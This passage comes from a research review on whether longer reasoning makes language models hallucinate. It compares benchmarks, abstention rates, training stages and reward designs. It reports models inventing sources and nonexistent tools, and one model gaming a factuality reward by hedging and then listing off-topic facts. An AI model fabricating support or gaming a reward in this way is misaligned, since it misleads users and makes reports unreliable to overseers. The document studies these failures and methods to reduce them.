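| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5 mini attempted nearly every question. With 300 tokens of reasoning, it declined more than a third of them without being instructed to. A little reasoning apparently helps this model detect when it lacks an answer, but a lot of reasoning partly undoes the benefit. The Qwen models' accuracy did not improve, so their entire reduction in wrong answers came from abstention.

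On FRAMES, whose questions take more working out, reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 14.6% to 64.9%. It also raised the hallucination rate from 10.4% to 15.4%, because without reasoning the model had declined to answer three-quarters of the questions.

### Questions that the models used to decline

To find out where the additional errors came from, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same question at two reasoning levels. They kept the questions where exactly one response was a hallucination and checked whether the other was correct or an abstention.

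For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new hallucinations at high reasoning effort were on questions the model had declined to answer at low effort. The figure was above 85% on the other two benchmarks. Longer reasoning therefore seldom replaced a right answer with a wrong one, although a model that gets few questions right has few right answers that could be replaced.

Most of the improvements also came from abstention. When Grok-3 mini hallucinated on SimpleQA at low effort but not at high effort, the high-effort response was an abstention in 93.1% of cases, compared with 88.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. With longer reasoning, these models abstained more often rather than recalling more, while gpt-oss-20b abstained less often. The experiment does not explain this difference.

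Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES was an exception. When Zhao and colleagues doubled its budget from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the hallucinations that disappeared became correct answers. In one example, the model had the facts but needed more tokens to combine them. The question was who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the summary of the model's reasoning stops at her new birth year, 1958, and the model answers Harold Macmillan. With 512, it gets as far as 1968 and correctly answers Harold Wilson.

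An additional experiment suggests that generating more tokens does not in itself increase hallucination. Instead of extending one trace, Zhao and colleagues had five models answer each question up to 15 times independently and took the majority answer. This also adds reasoning, but hallucination rates fell in all five models, by 8 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, about 5 for o3-mini and over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Accuracy mostly stayed the same. Most of the drop again came from models abstaining, which accounted for 74% of the hallucinations that GPT-5 mini avoided on SimpleQA.

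This is probably because a model that doesn't know a date will scatter its guesses over several years, while every "I don't know" counts as the same answer and can win the vote. Majority voting therefore makes "I don't know" a more likely final answer when attempts disagree. A single long trace contains the same kind of disagreement, but the model has to settle it with all its earlier guesses in view. Comparing the two doesn't cleanly test whether building on earlier guesses does harm, because voting also changes how the final answer is chosen.

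### Inside the longer traces

One SimpleQA question asks in which year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b considers 2011, 2012 and 2014 within a few lines, writes that it is uncertain and answers "I don't know".

At high effort, the model begins just as tentatively, suggesting 2008, 2004 and 2005. It then supports 2005 by writing that it recalls reading an announcement from that year, that his CV may list the award, and that the 2005 list on the AAAI website includes his name. It had no access to any of these sources. After several rounds of doubt and "checking", it writes that it is "fairly sure" and answers 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

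The trace also contains a less obvious error near the start, the claim that AAAI named its first fellows in 2001. That claim would rule out the right answer, and the model never tries an earlier year.

One FRAMES question is about the villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. The model wrongly dates *Wonderlands* to 2024 at both effort levels. At low effort it gives up, while at high effort it settles on a game from 2014, invents an alien vessel called the Ark as its main villain, and attributes this description to Wikipedia. Late in the high-effort trace, the model mentions that *Borderlands 2* came out in 2012, ten years before 2022, but it rejects the idea within a sentence. *Borderlands 2* was the right game, and the correct answer was its villain, Handsome Jack.

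Zhao and colleagues say such traces show confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They also measured where in the trace the final, wrong answer first appears. On SimpleQA, it was on average 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. Wrong answers also recurred more often in the longer traces.

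These positions are shares of the trace's length, so an earlier position in a longer trace does not mean that the model commits to the wrong answer after fewer tokens. Suppose that a low-effort trace has 100 tokens and a high-effort one has 800, in line with the more than eightfold increase that Zhao and colleagues report. The wrong answer would then first appear around token 46 in the short trace and around token 138 in the long one. The text after it would grow from 54 tokens to 662, which leaves far more room for elaboration.

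The analysis also covers only wrong answers. Correct answers may appear just as early in long traces and recur just as often, in which case repetition would be a general feature of long traces. The examples are good evidence that a model can invent support for a guess and then answer confidently, but they don't establish that the invented support caused it to answer.

### A limit on what reasoning can add

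Zhao and colleagues offer an argument from information theory for why accuracy stops improving. It applies to questions about arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday.

Let $A$ be the correct answer to such a question, $M$ the trained model, $T$ everything the model writes while reasoning, and $R$ its final response. The mutual information $I(A;R)$ is the reduction in uncertainty about $A$ from seeing $R$, measured in bits. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

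The model writes $T$ on the basis of the question, its weights and some random draws. Of these, only the weights can carry information about which of the possible answers is correct, because they may have picked it up in training. The question by itself doesn't favour any answer, and neither do the random draws. The trace therefore can't contain more information about the answer than the model already did. The model then chooses $R$ on the basis of the trace, and that step can't add anything either:

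$$I(A;R) \le I(A;T) \le I(A;M).$$

This is a case of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source.

The second part of the argument turns this into a limit on accuracy. Suppose there are $m$ equally likely answers, so the initial uncertainty is $\log_2 m$ bits. Someone who sees the model's response still has $\log_2 m - I(A;R)$ bits of uncertainty left. They could remove it by learning two things: whether the response is right, which takes at most one bit, and, if it is wrong, which answer is right, which takes at most $\log_2 m$ bits. If the response is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

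$$\log_2 m - I(A;R) \le 1 + P_e \log_2 m.$$

Rearranging this, and using the first inequality to replace $I(A;R)$ with $I(A;M)$, gives

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;M) + 1}{\log_2 m}.$$

An abstention counts as an error in this formula. The length of the reasoning doesn't appear in it.

For a question with 1,000 equally likely answers, $\log_2 m$ is about 9.97. If the model learned nothing about the answer in training, $I(A;M)$ is zero and the chance of error is at least $1 - 1/9.97$, or about 90%. The bound is correct but loose, because the model can only guess and would actually be wrong 99.9% of the time. If the model instead learned the answers to 30% of such questions and nothing about the others, it has about $0.3 \times 9.97 \approx 3$ bits per question on average, and the bound limits its accuracy to about 40%. It would actually get about 30% right, however long it reasoned.

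The argument is sound, but it only sets a ceiling on accuracy, without showing how close a given model is to it. GPT-5 doubled its accuracy on SimpleQA when Zhao and colleagues switched reasoning on, so it must have been well below its ceiling without reasoning. They call such cases compute-limited, because the information is in the weights but the model needs more computation to retrieve it. They did not measure how much information any model has about the SimpleQA questions, so the bound is equally compatible with a plateau and with further gains.

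### Why the limit doesn't predict more fabrication

A ceiling on accuracy doesn't determine how often a model should be wrong, because the model can abstain. As OpenAI points out in its analysis of hallucination, a model that always responds "I don't know" makes no errors. Its accuracy stays at zero, which is within any ceiling, however long it reasons.

The number of false answers depends on how many questions the model attempts:

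$$\text{hallucination rate} = \text{answer rate} - \text{accuracy}.$$

Suppose longer reasoning makes a model attempt more questions but doesn't help it recall more answers, so its accuracy stays at 20% of all questions. If it attempts 40% of the questions, its hallucination rate, the share of all questions it answers wrongly, is 20%. If it attempts 60%, the hallucination rate doubles to 40%, and at 80% it reaches 60%, because every additional answer is wrong. The share of attempted answers that are wrong also rises, from a half to two-thirds and then three-quarters.

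The ceiling on accuracy matters once the answer rate is high. In the example with 1,000 possible answers and no information, the bound limits accuracy to 10%, so a model that attempts 90% of such questions must get at least 80% of them wrong. But the mathematics doesn't imply that the answer rate rises with longer reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report that rise as an observation and leave its cause to future work. Training may be responsible, since it can reward guessing.

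If missing information is the problem, longer reasoning should help more when the model can look things up. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy did not change and its hallucination rate rose by more than 10 percentage points.

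This is the clearest evidence for their explanation, because the same model reasoned for longer in both conditions. However, a model with a search tool presumably also runs more searches at higher effort, so the improvement may come from the additional documents rather than from reasoning about them. OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT conversations with browsing shows the same pattern, with 4.5% of claims from gpt-5-thinking incorrect, compared with 9.6% from gpt-5-main. But these are different models, so the length of the reasoning may not be the reason.

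### Concepts that don't exist

SimpleQA questions all have answers, whereas *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about things that don't exist, so any information the model offers is a fabrication. *PhantomBench* recombined parts of real names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and kept only those that did not occur in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Some questions ask whether the thing exists. Others assume it does and ask what it means, when it began or where it happened. The hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the model does not abstain.

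The two models that the study classes as reasoning models often fabricated answers to questions that presuppose an invented term is real. When asked what such a term meant, gpt-oss-20b made up a meaning 54.8% of the time at low effort, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 67.0% of the time. The rates for five of the six main comparison models ranged from 9.1% to 54.6%. The sixth, Gemma 3 12B, had a rate of 87.3%, so a model can fabricate often without being trained to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering but which the study puts in a separate group, had a rate of 40.5%.

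When asked only whether a term existed, gpt-oss-20b at medium effort wrongly accepted 2.4% of the invented terms, the lowest rate of any model in the main comparison. Its problem seems to be that it goes along with a question's premise, even when it could have rejected that premise if asked directly whether the term existed.

The improvement in gpt-oss-20b from low to medium effort is less informative than it looks, because the rates include only finished answers and the model often ran out of tokens before answering at medium effort.

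| Question about an invented term | Hallucination rate, low effort | Hallucination rate, medium effort | Answers finished at medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1% | 2.4% | 97.9% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% | 41.0% | 80.5% |
| When did it begin? | 55.0% | 30.5% | 51.0% |
| Where did it begin? | 72.7% | 43.9% | 24.5% |

The largest reduction, for places, is based on a quarter of the questions. If the model tends to reason for longer on questions where it is more likely to fabricate, the fabrication rate will be lower among finished answers than it would have been for the full set. In the worst case, where every unfinished answer would have been a fabrication, the rate for meanings at medium effort would be 52.5%, still slightly below the low-effort rate. The other reductions would all disappear, including those for invented events and works. At high effort, the model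 finished between 0% and 27% of its answers, too few for *PhantomBench* to report rates.

*PhantomBench* therefore provides no evidence that a larger reasoning budget increases fabrication, and only weak evidence that it reduces it. The paper's suggested explanation is that reasoning helps models recall facts, but there are no facts to recall about a concept that doesn't exist. Perhaps the extra tokens help the model notice that it recognizes the parts of the name but not the whole.

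In Zhao and colleagues' study, the same model's hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points with more effort. The two results don't contradict each other outright. Zhao and colleagues compared low with high effort, which *PhantomBench* could not do. Their prompt also invited the model to abstain, so at low effort it declined many questions that it might answer at higher effort. *PhantomBench* did not invite the model to abstain, and at low effort gpt-oss-20b already fabricated answers to more than half of the questions about meanings, dates and places.

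Counting abstentions as safe also somewhat understates how often every model makes false claims. *PhantomBench* examined 64 responses in which a model had abstained and found false claims about something else in 17% of them.

### Newer models at different settings

The company Artificial Analysis publishes results for some models at several reasoning settings. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and gives one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly, which is the measure Zhao and colleagues use.

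The table applies this conversion to *AA-Omniscience* results from March 2026.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Wrong ÷ not correct | Wrong ÷ all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 18% | 88% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 22% | 42% | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 24% | 54% | 41% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 28% | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-5, low | 37% | 76% | 47% |
| GPT-5, medium | 39% | 80% | 49% |
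| GPT-5, high | 41% | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 29% | 61% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 38% | 61% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2, xhigh | 44% | 80% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 14% | 87% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 16% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low | 47% | 85% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 56% | 91% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 45% | 76% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 46% | 61% | 33% |

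GPT-5 mini repeats the pattern from SimpleQA on a different set of questions. Some reasoning cuts its wrong answers by more than half, but further reasoning reverses about a fifth of that reduction. Wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b also rise, as in Zhao and colleagues' study, but by much less, probably because the model already attempted most questions at low effort.

Whether Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated more at the higher setting depends on the denominator. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model didn't get right, and it rose from 85% to 91%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 45% to 40%. The model answered more questions correctly at the higher setting, but it declined a smaller share of the rest. A user who asks the same questions at both settings would see fewer false answers at the higher one.

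GPT-5 is a milder case. Between low and high effort, the benchmark's rate rose by 6 points, but as a share of all questions, wrong answers rose by only about 1 point and correct answers by 3. In GPT-5.2, the increase is clear on both measures. From the medium to the highest setting, correct answers rose by 6 points and wrong ones by 7, because the model declined far fewer questions.

Few such comparisons exist for the newest models, and the available ones show little change between the upper effort settings. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's net score on *AA-Omniscience* was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 66% of questions correctly at its second-highest setting and 67% at its highest.

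Models differ by much more than that. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported hallucination rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. On the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy there, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of all questions wrong, or roughly two-thirds of those it doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 both reason at length, so length can't account for the difference between them.

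OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are far lower, at 12.2% and 4.2%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that the company's announcement had temporarily listed them as 9.4% and 2% before returning to the original numbers. The two models rank in the same order in every version, but percentages from different tests can't be compared.

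## Is the cause longer reasoning or the training behind it?

Much of the belief that reasoning causes fabrication comes from a comparison between models that all reason. OpenAI (2025) tested o3 and o4-mini and reported in their April system card that both gave more false answers to questions about people than the older o1. The company did not know why. The new models may have reasoned for longer, but OpenAI had also trained them differently, and later experiments show that training can raise or lower fabrication with little change in the length of reasoning.

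### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

PersonQA is OpenAI's own set of questions about people. The last column below assumes that both published rates are shares of all questions.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
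| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, but it also gave more right ones. Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 did. If the two models did equally well on the questions o1 attempted, o3 got 12 of the extra 29 right and 17 wrong. OpenAI described this as a tendency to "make more claims overall". The company attributed o4-mini's results to its size, since smaller models know less about the world.

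*Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, a commentary from 2025, argues that reasoning is probably not the cause. GPT-4o, which does not write a reasoning trace, had also begun to decline fewer questions and hallucinate more. The commentary suggests that the cause may be a change earlier in OpenAI's training. This explanation fits the published rates, but there are too few of them to establish it.

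OpenAI has since replaced all of these models. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), citing press coverage, gives hallucination rates for later ones of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These figures aren't PersonQA scores, so they can't be compared with o3's 33%, but they all come from reasoning models. Accuracy has also risen. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly.

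### Why comparing models can't isolate length

Let $h(w, s)$ be the hallucination rate of a model with weights $w$ when reasoning is on or off. Comparing a reasoning model (weights $w_1$) with the model it came from (weights $w_0$) measures two effects at once:

$$h(w_1,\text{on}) - h(w_0,\text{off}) = \underbrace{h(w_1,\text{on}) - h(w_1,\text{off})}_{\text{writing a trace}} + \underbrace{h(w_1,\text{off}) - h(w_0,\text{off})}_{\text{changing the weights}}$$

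A 10-point rise in fabrication could combine a 15-point increase from the new weights with a 5-point decrease from the reasoning trace. Researchers can separate the two effects only in a model that can answer both with and without reasoning, and o1 and o3 always reason. Even in a model that can do both, the separation is incomplete, because training also affects what the model writes in its trace.

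### One stage of training or two

Some developers skip one of the two usual training stages, either imitating worked examples or reinforcement learning. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, which has easier trivia questions. The table shows nine of these comparisons, with each arrow running from the counterpart's accuracy to the reasoning model's.

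| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Reinforcement only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
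| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Imitation only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models trained with both stages improved on both tests. The other eight all had lower average accuracy than their counterparts. All of these models reason before they answer, so that alone can't explain why some improved and others got worse.

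It is less clear that the number of training stages explains the difference. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they compared released models instead of training their own, so the data and the amount of training also differ. The two-stage models include companies' flagship products, which probably had broader training. Qwen3-32B's gain, however, is an effect of reasoning, because both of its scores come from the same weights, with reasoning off and on.

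The table also shows accuracy, which counts abstentions, unfinished answers and fabrications all as wrong. Some models got stuck repeating one flawed idea, in the worst cases until they ran out of room to answer. This repetition appeared in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong responses on SimpleQA and 5.6% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's.

Reasoning training may make a model worse at producing facts it still has. Yao and colleagues measured how far training had moved models' weights, and on average DeepMath-Zero's had moved almost 300 times less than GLM-4-Z1-32B's. Yet DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA, while GLM-4-Z1-32B gained almost three. This suggests that DeepMath-Zero still had most of the facts, though the comparison is rough because the two models differ in size and design.

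Training also changed the models' calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that agreed with the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1-32B but rose from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B. When the gap is large, confidence is a poor guide to when a model should abstain.

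They also trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right, and they report an accuracy of only 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero. This is hard to accept, because reversing the classifier's predictions would give 84.5% accuracy. Nine of the ten values they report are also identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, so the table probably contains the wrong numbers.

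### The same models on other tests

DeepSeek-R1 did better than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, on those short questions but worse on long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first posted in August 2025) used six sets of prompts that call for detailed answers, such as biographies. Software split each answer into claims and searched the web for support.

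Factual precision averaged 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and 44.7% for R1. It was 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and 38.3% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same company. QwQ's answers contained more supported claims than Qwen2.5's (27 against 22), so its precision may be lower partly because it attempted more detail. That can't explain R1's lower precision, since its answers contained fewer supported claims than V3's (27 against 31). Perhaps R1 is better at retrieving a single fact but more likely to add unsupported details to a long answer. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code neglected factuality, but the models they compared differ in both weights and reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

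Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, also found that R1 did worse than V3, using three hallucination tests. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than the non-reasoning GPT-4o on all three.

Some of their lowest scores may not reflect fabrication. In one test, the model must choose which of two answers is correct, so random guessing would score about 50%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

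### Rewarding only the final answer

Li and Ng offer a theory of how reinforcement learning could cause hallucination when the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. In the simplest version, each attempt $y$ at a question $x$ changes the weights in the direction

$$g = R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$, and $R(y)$ is the reward. The gradient $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction that makes $y$ more likely. A wrong answer has zero reward and produces no change.

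Suppose the model is right with probability $p$, and a right answer produces an update $v$. The average update is then $pv$, and the variance is $p(1-p)\|v\|^2$. Relative to the average, the standard deviation is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

This is 1 for a question the model gets right half the time, and about 10 for one it gets right 1% of the time. On hard questions, training therefore goes for long stretches without a signal and occasionally makes a large jump. Li and Ng expect this to make training unstable.

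They also argue that the model has to keep its entropy high, spreading probability over many different outputs, because it can't learn from a right answer until it has produced one. More varied outputs would include more fabricated ones. The reward itself doesn't favour variety, though, since a model gets the most reward by giving the right answer every time. Successful learning may need high entropy, but the theory doesn't show that training produces it.

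A model can get stuck in the opposite way too. If it always gives the same wrong answer, it never receives a reward, so $g$ is always zero and no update pushes it toward a better answer. Li and Ng call this a spurious local optimum.

Unstable updates and local optima better explain why training might fail to remove fabrications than why it would add new ones. The simpler fact that the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning trace is true may matter more. A trace that reaches the right answer through an invented fact earns the full reward, and training makes the invention more likely along with the rest of the trace.

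Li and Ng's remedy rewards individual steps. They split the trace into sentences and have a checker compare each one with relevant passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. They add the average score to the reward for the answer. Training normally makes all of a response's tokens more likely if the response does better than other attempts at the same question. Li and Ng's method instead makes the tokens of contradicted sentences less likely, even in those better responses. It also makes the tokens of supported sentences more likely in worse-than-average responses.

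Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Training on the same data with a reward for only the final answer produced responses of about the same length but clearly lower factuality scores. This is good evidence that the reward affects factuality independently of length. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a later study of small reasoning models, argues that methods like Li and Ng's don't penalize unfaithful steps precisely enough.

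### No credit for "I don't know"

A reward of 1 or 0 also treats an abstention as a wrong answer. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argue that most benchmarks do the same, and that this is why hallucination persists after training meant to remove it. They compare a model that always signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates with one that is identical except that it guesses when unsure. The second model scores higher on most benchmarks, so developers who optimize for those benchmarks will favour it.

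Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points and an abstention earns $r$. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering if

$$p - k(1-p) > r, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{r+k}{1+k}.$$

When wrong answers carry no penalty and abstaining earns nothing ($k = r = 0$), the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right, even a 1-in-365 chance of naming a birthday. If a wrong answer loses a point, as on *AA-Omniscience*, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. If wrong answers carry no penalty but abstaining earns 0.3 points, it should answer only when it is more than 30% sure.

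*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by adding a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning. Adjusting this reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

This incentive fits o3's results well, because o3 attempted far more questions than o1. But it isn't specific to reasoning, since a model that answers immediately has the same incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues also argue that models already fabricate after pretraining. They expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once.

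The training incentive might still explain why longer reasoning makes some models attempt more questions, even though their weights don't change. If training never rewarded abstaining, almost every long trace it reinforced would have ended in an answer, and the model could have learned to end long traces that way. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by training the same model with and without a reward for abstaining, then varying how long it reasons.

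### Inventing tools

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to separate the effect of training from that of reasoning. It tests how models respond when they lack a tool they need, such as a program that looks up the current time. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The hallucination rate is the share of 296 responses in which the model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

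| Comparison | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard → trained to imitate R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before → after reinforcement learning without reasoning | 34.8% → 41.4% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before → after reinforcement learning with reasoning | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
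| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

The best evidence for training as a cause comes from an experiment not in the table. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics problems that involved no tools. As the model got better at mathematics, it invented and misused tools more often, a habit it can't have picked up from examples of tool use. But its reasoning traces may also have changed, so the experiment doesn't rule out that training had its effect through the reasoning.

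The Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, so comparing the two modes separates the effect of the reasoning trace from the effect of training. The hallucination rate rose with reasoning on in all four comparisons, but three of the rises were small. For example, Qwen3-8B went from 12 hallucinated responses to 16 when no tool was available. Only Qwen3-8B's 21-point rise with an irrelevant tool is clearly more than chance, and it is good evidence that writing a trace can itself cause this kind of error.

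Yin and colleagues rely more on the two rows with reinforcement learning. Both versions used the same data and reward, but only one had to reason before calling a tool. They conclude that the increase is associated with the reasoning step more than with reinforcement learning in general.

The gap is large, but the reasoning version also learned the training task much better. Its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the other version, so it may just have acquired a stronger habit of calling tools. The two versions also differ in both their weights and their use of a reasoning trace. Testing the reasoning version with reasoning switched off would show how much of the increase persists with the trained weights alone.

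General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Its score on a test of following instructions fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%, and it got better at using tools that did exist. Telling it not to use tools it didn't have only reduced how often it did so from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses reduced the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered the model's score on the training task from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two remedies tried on one model.

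### Training models to fabricate less

If long reasoning inevitably caused fabrication, training a model to reason at length about facts should make it less accurate. Chen and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a model that does not normally reason. They first trained it on examples of factual reasoning and then used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + 0.1 \cdot B,$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer, $F$ is the number that a web search supports, and $B$ is 1 if another model prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise.

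The reasoning traces grew sharply early in reinforcement learning, then levelled off. Factual precision rose from 45.0% for the original model to 68.1% for the trained one. Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, while unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.8, so the model didn't become more precise by saying less.

The reward includes the term $B$ because models exploited simpler rewards. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said it had few details about him and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

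So a model can reason at length and fabricate less than it did without reasoning. The reasoning may not have caused the improvement, because the same reward might have worked as well on direct answers. Chen and colleagues also used versions of the same claim checker for training and evaluation, and no human checked the results.

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, published in July 2026, addresses cases where reasoning does harm. When the researchers switched reasoning on in Qwen3-8B, 11.7% of its TriviaQA answers went from wrong to right and 7.5% went from right to wrong. Reasoning corrected more answers than it spoiled at all five model sizes they tested, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Some of these changes would probably occur even between two runs in the same mode, because the models choose tokens partly at random.

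Their training method, MARGO, has the model attempt each question six times with reasoning and twice without. Suppose all six reasoned answers are wrong and both direct ones are right. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the reasoned answers alone would teach the model nothing, because it compares each reward with the group's average and all six rewards are the same. MARGO averages over all eight answers. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, that average is −0.5. The reasoned answers fall below it, so training makes their reasoning traces less likely.

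MARGO raised average accuracy over six sets of questions from 22.8% to 25.5% in Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% in Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on before and after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data reached 23.3% and 27.9%. In Qwen3-4B, MARGO also made reasoning less likely to overturn a correct direct answer, while ordinary training barely changed how often this happened. At least some of the harm from reasoning therefore depends on how developers train the model. But the improvement disappeared when the researchers chose the training questions at random instead of selecting those where reasoning made a clear difference.

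It is also unclear whether the models fabricated less. MARGO gives a reward of −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions, so the model still gains by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Accuracy could rise by two or three points while the hallucination rate also rose.

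## Do early errors compound into later ones?

A model continues from everything it has already written in a response, so a false claim near the start could lead to others. People tend to use "error compounding" for three different claims. The weakest is that longer text contains more errors because it offers more chances to make one. The second is that the error rate rises as the text grows. The third is that an error causes further errors. Only the third is compounding in the strict sense, and evidence for the other two can easily be mistaken for evidence for it.

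### The arithmetic of error accumulation

Suppose a text makes $n$ claims and each is false with probability $e$. On average it contains $ne$ false claims, and the chance of at least one is $1 - (1-e)^n$. The first row of the table uses an error rate of 5%, and each of the other two rows changes one assumption. All the numbers are invented.

| Error rate | False claims in 40 | False claims in 80 | At least one in 40 | At least one in 80 |
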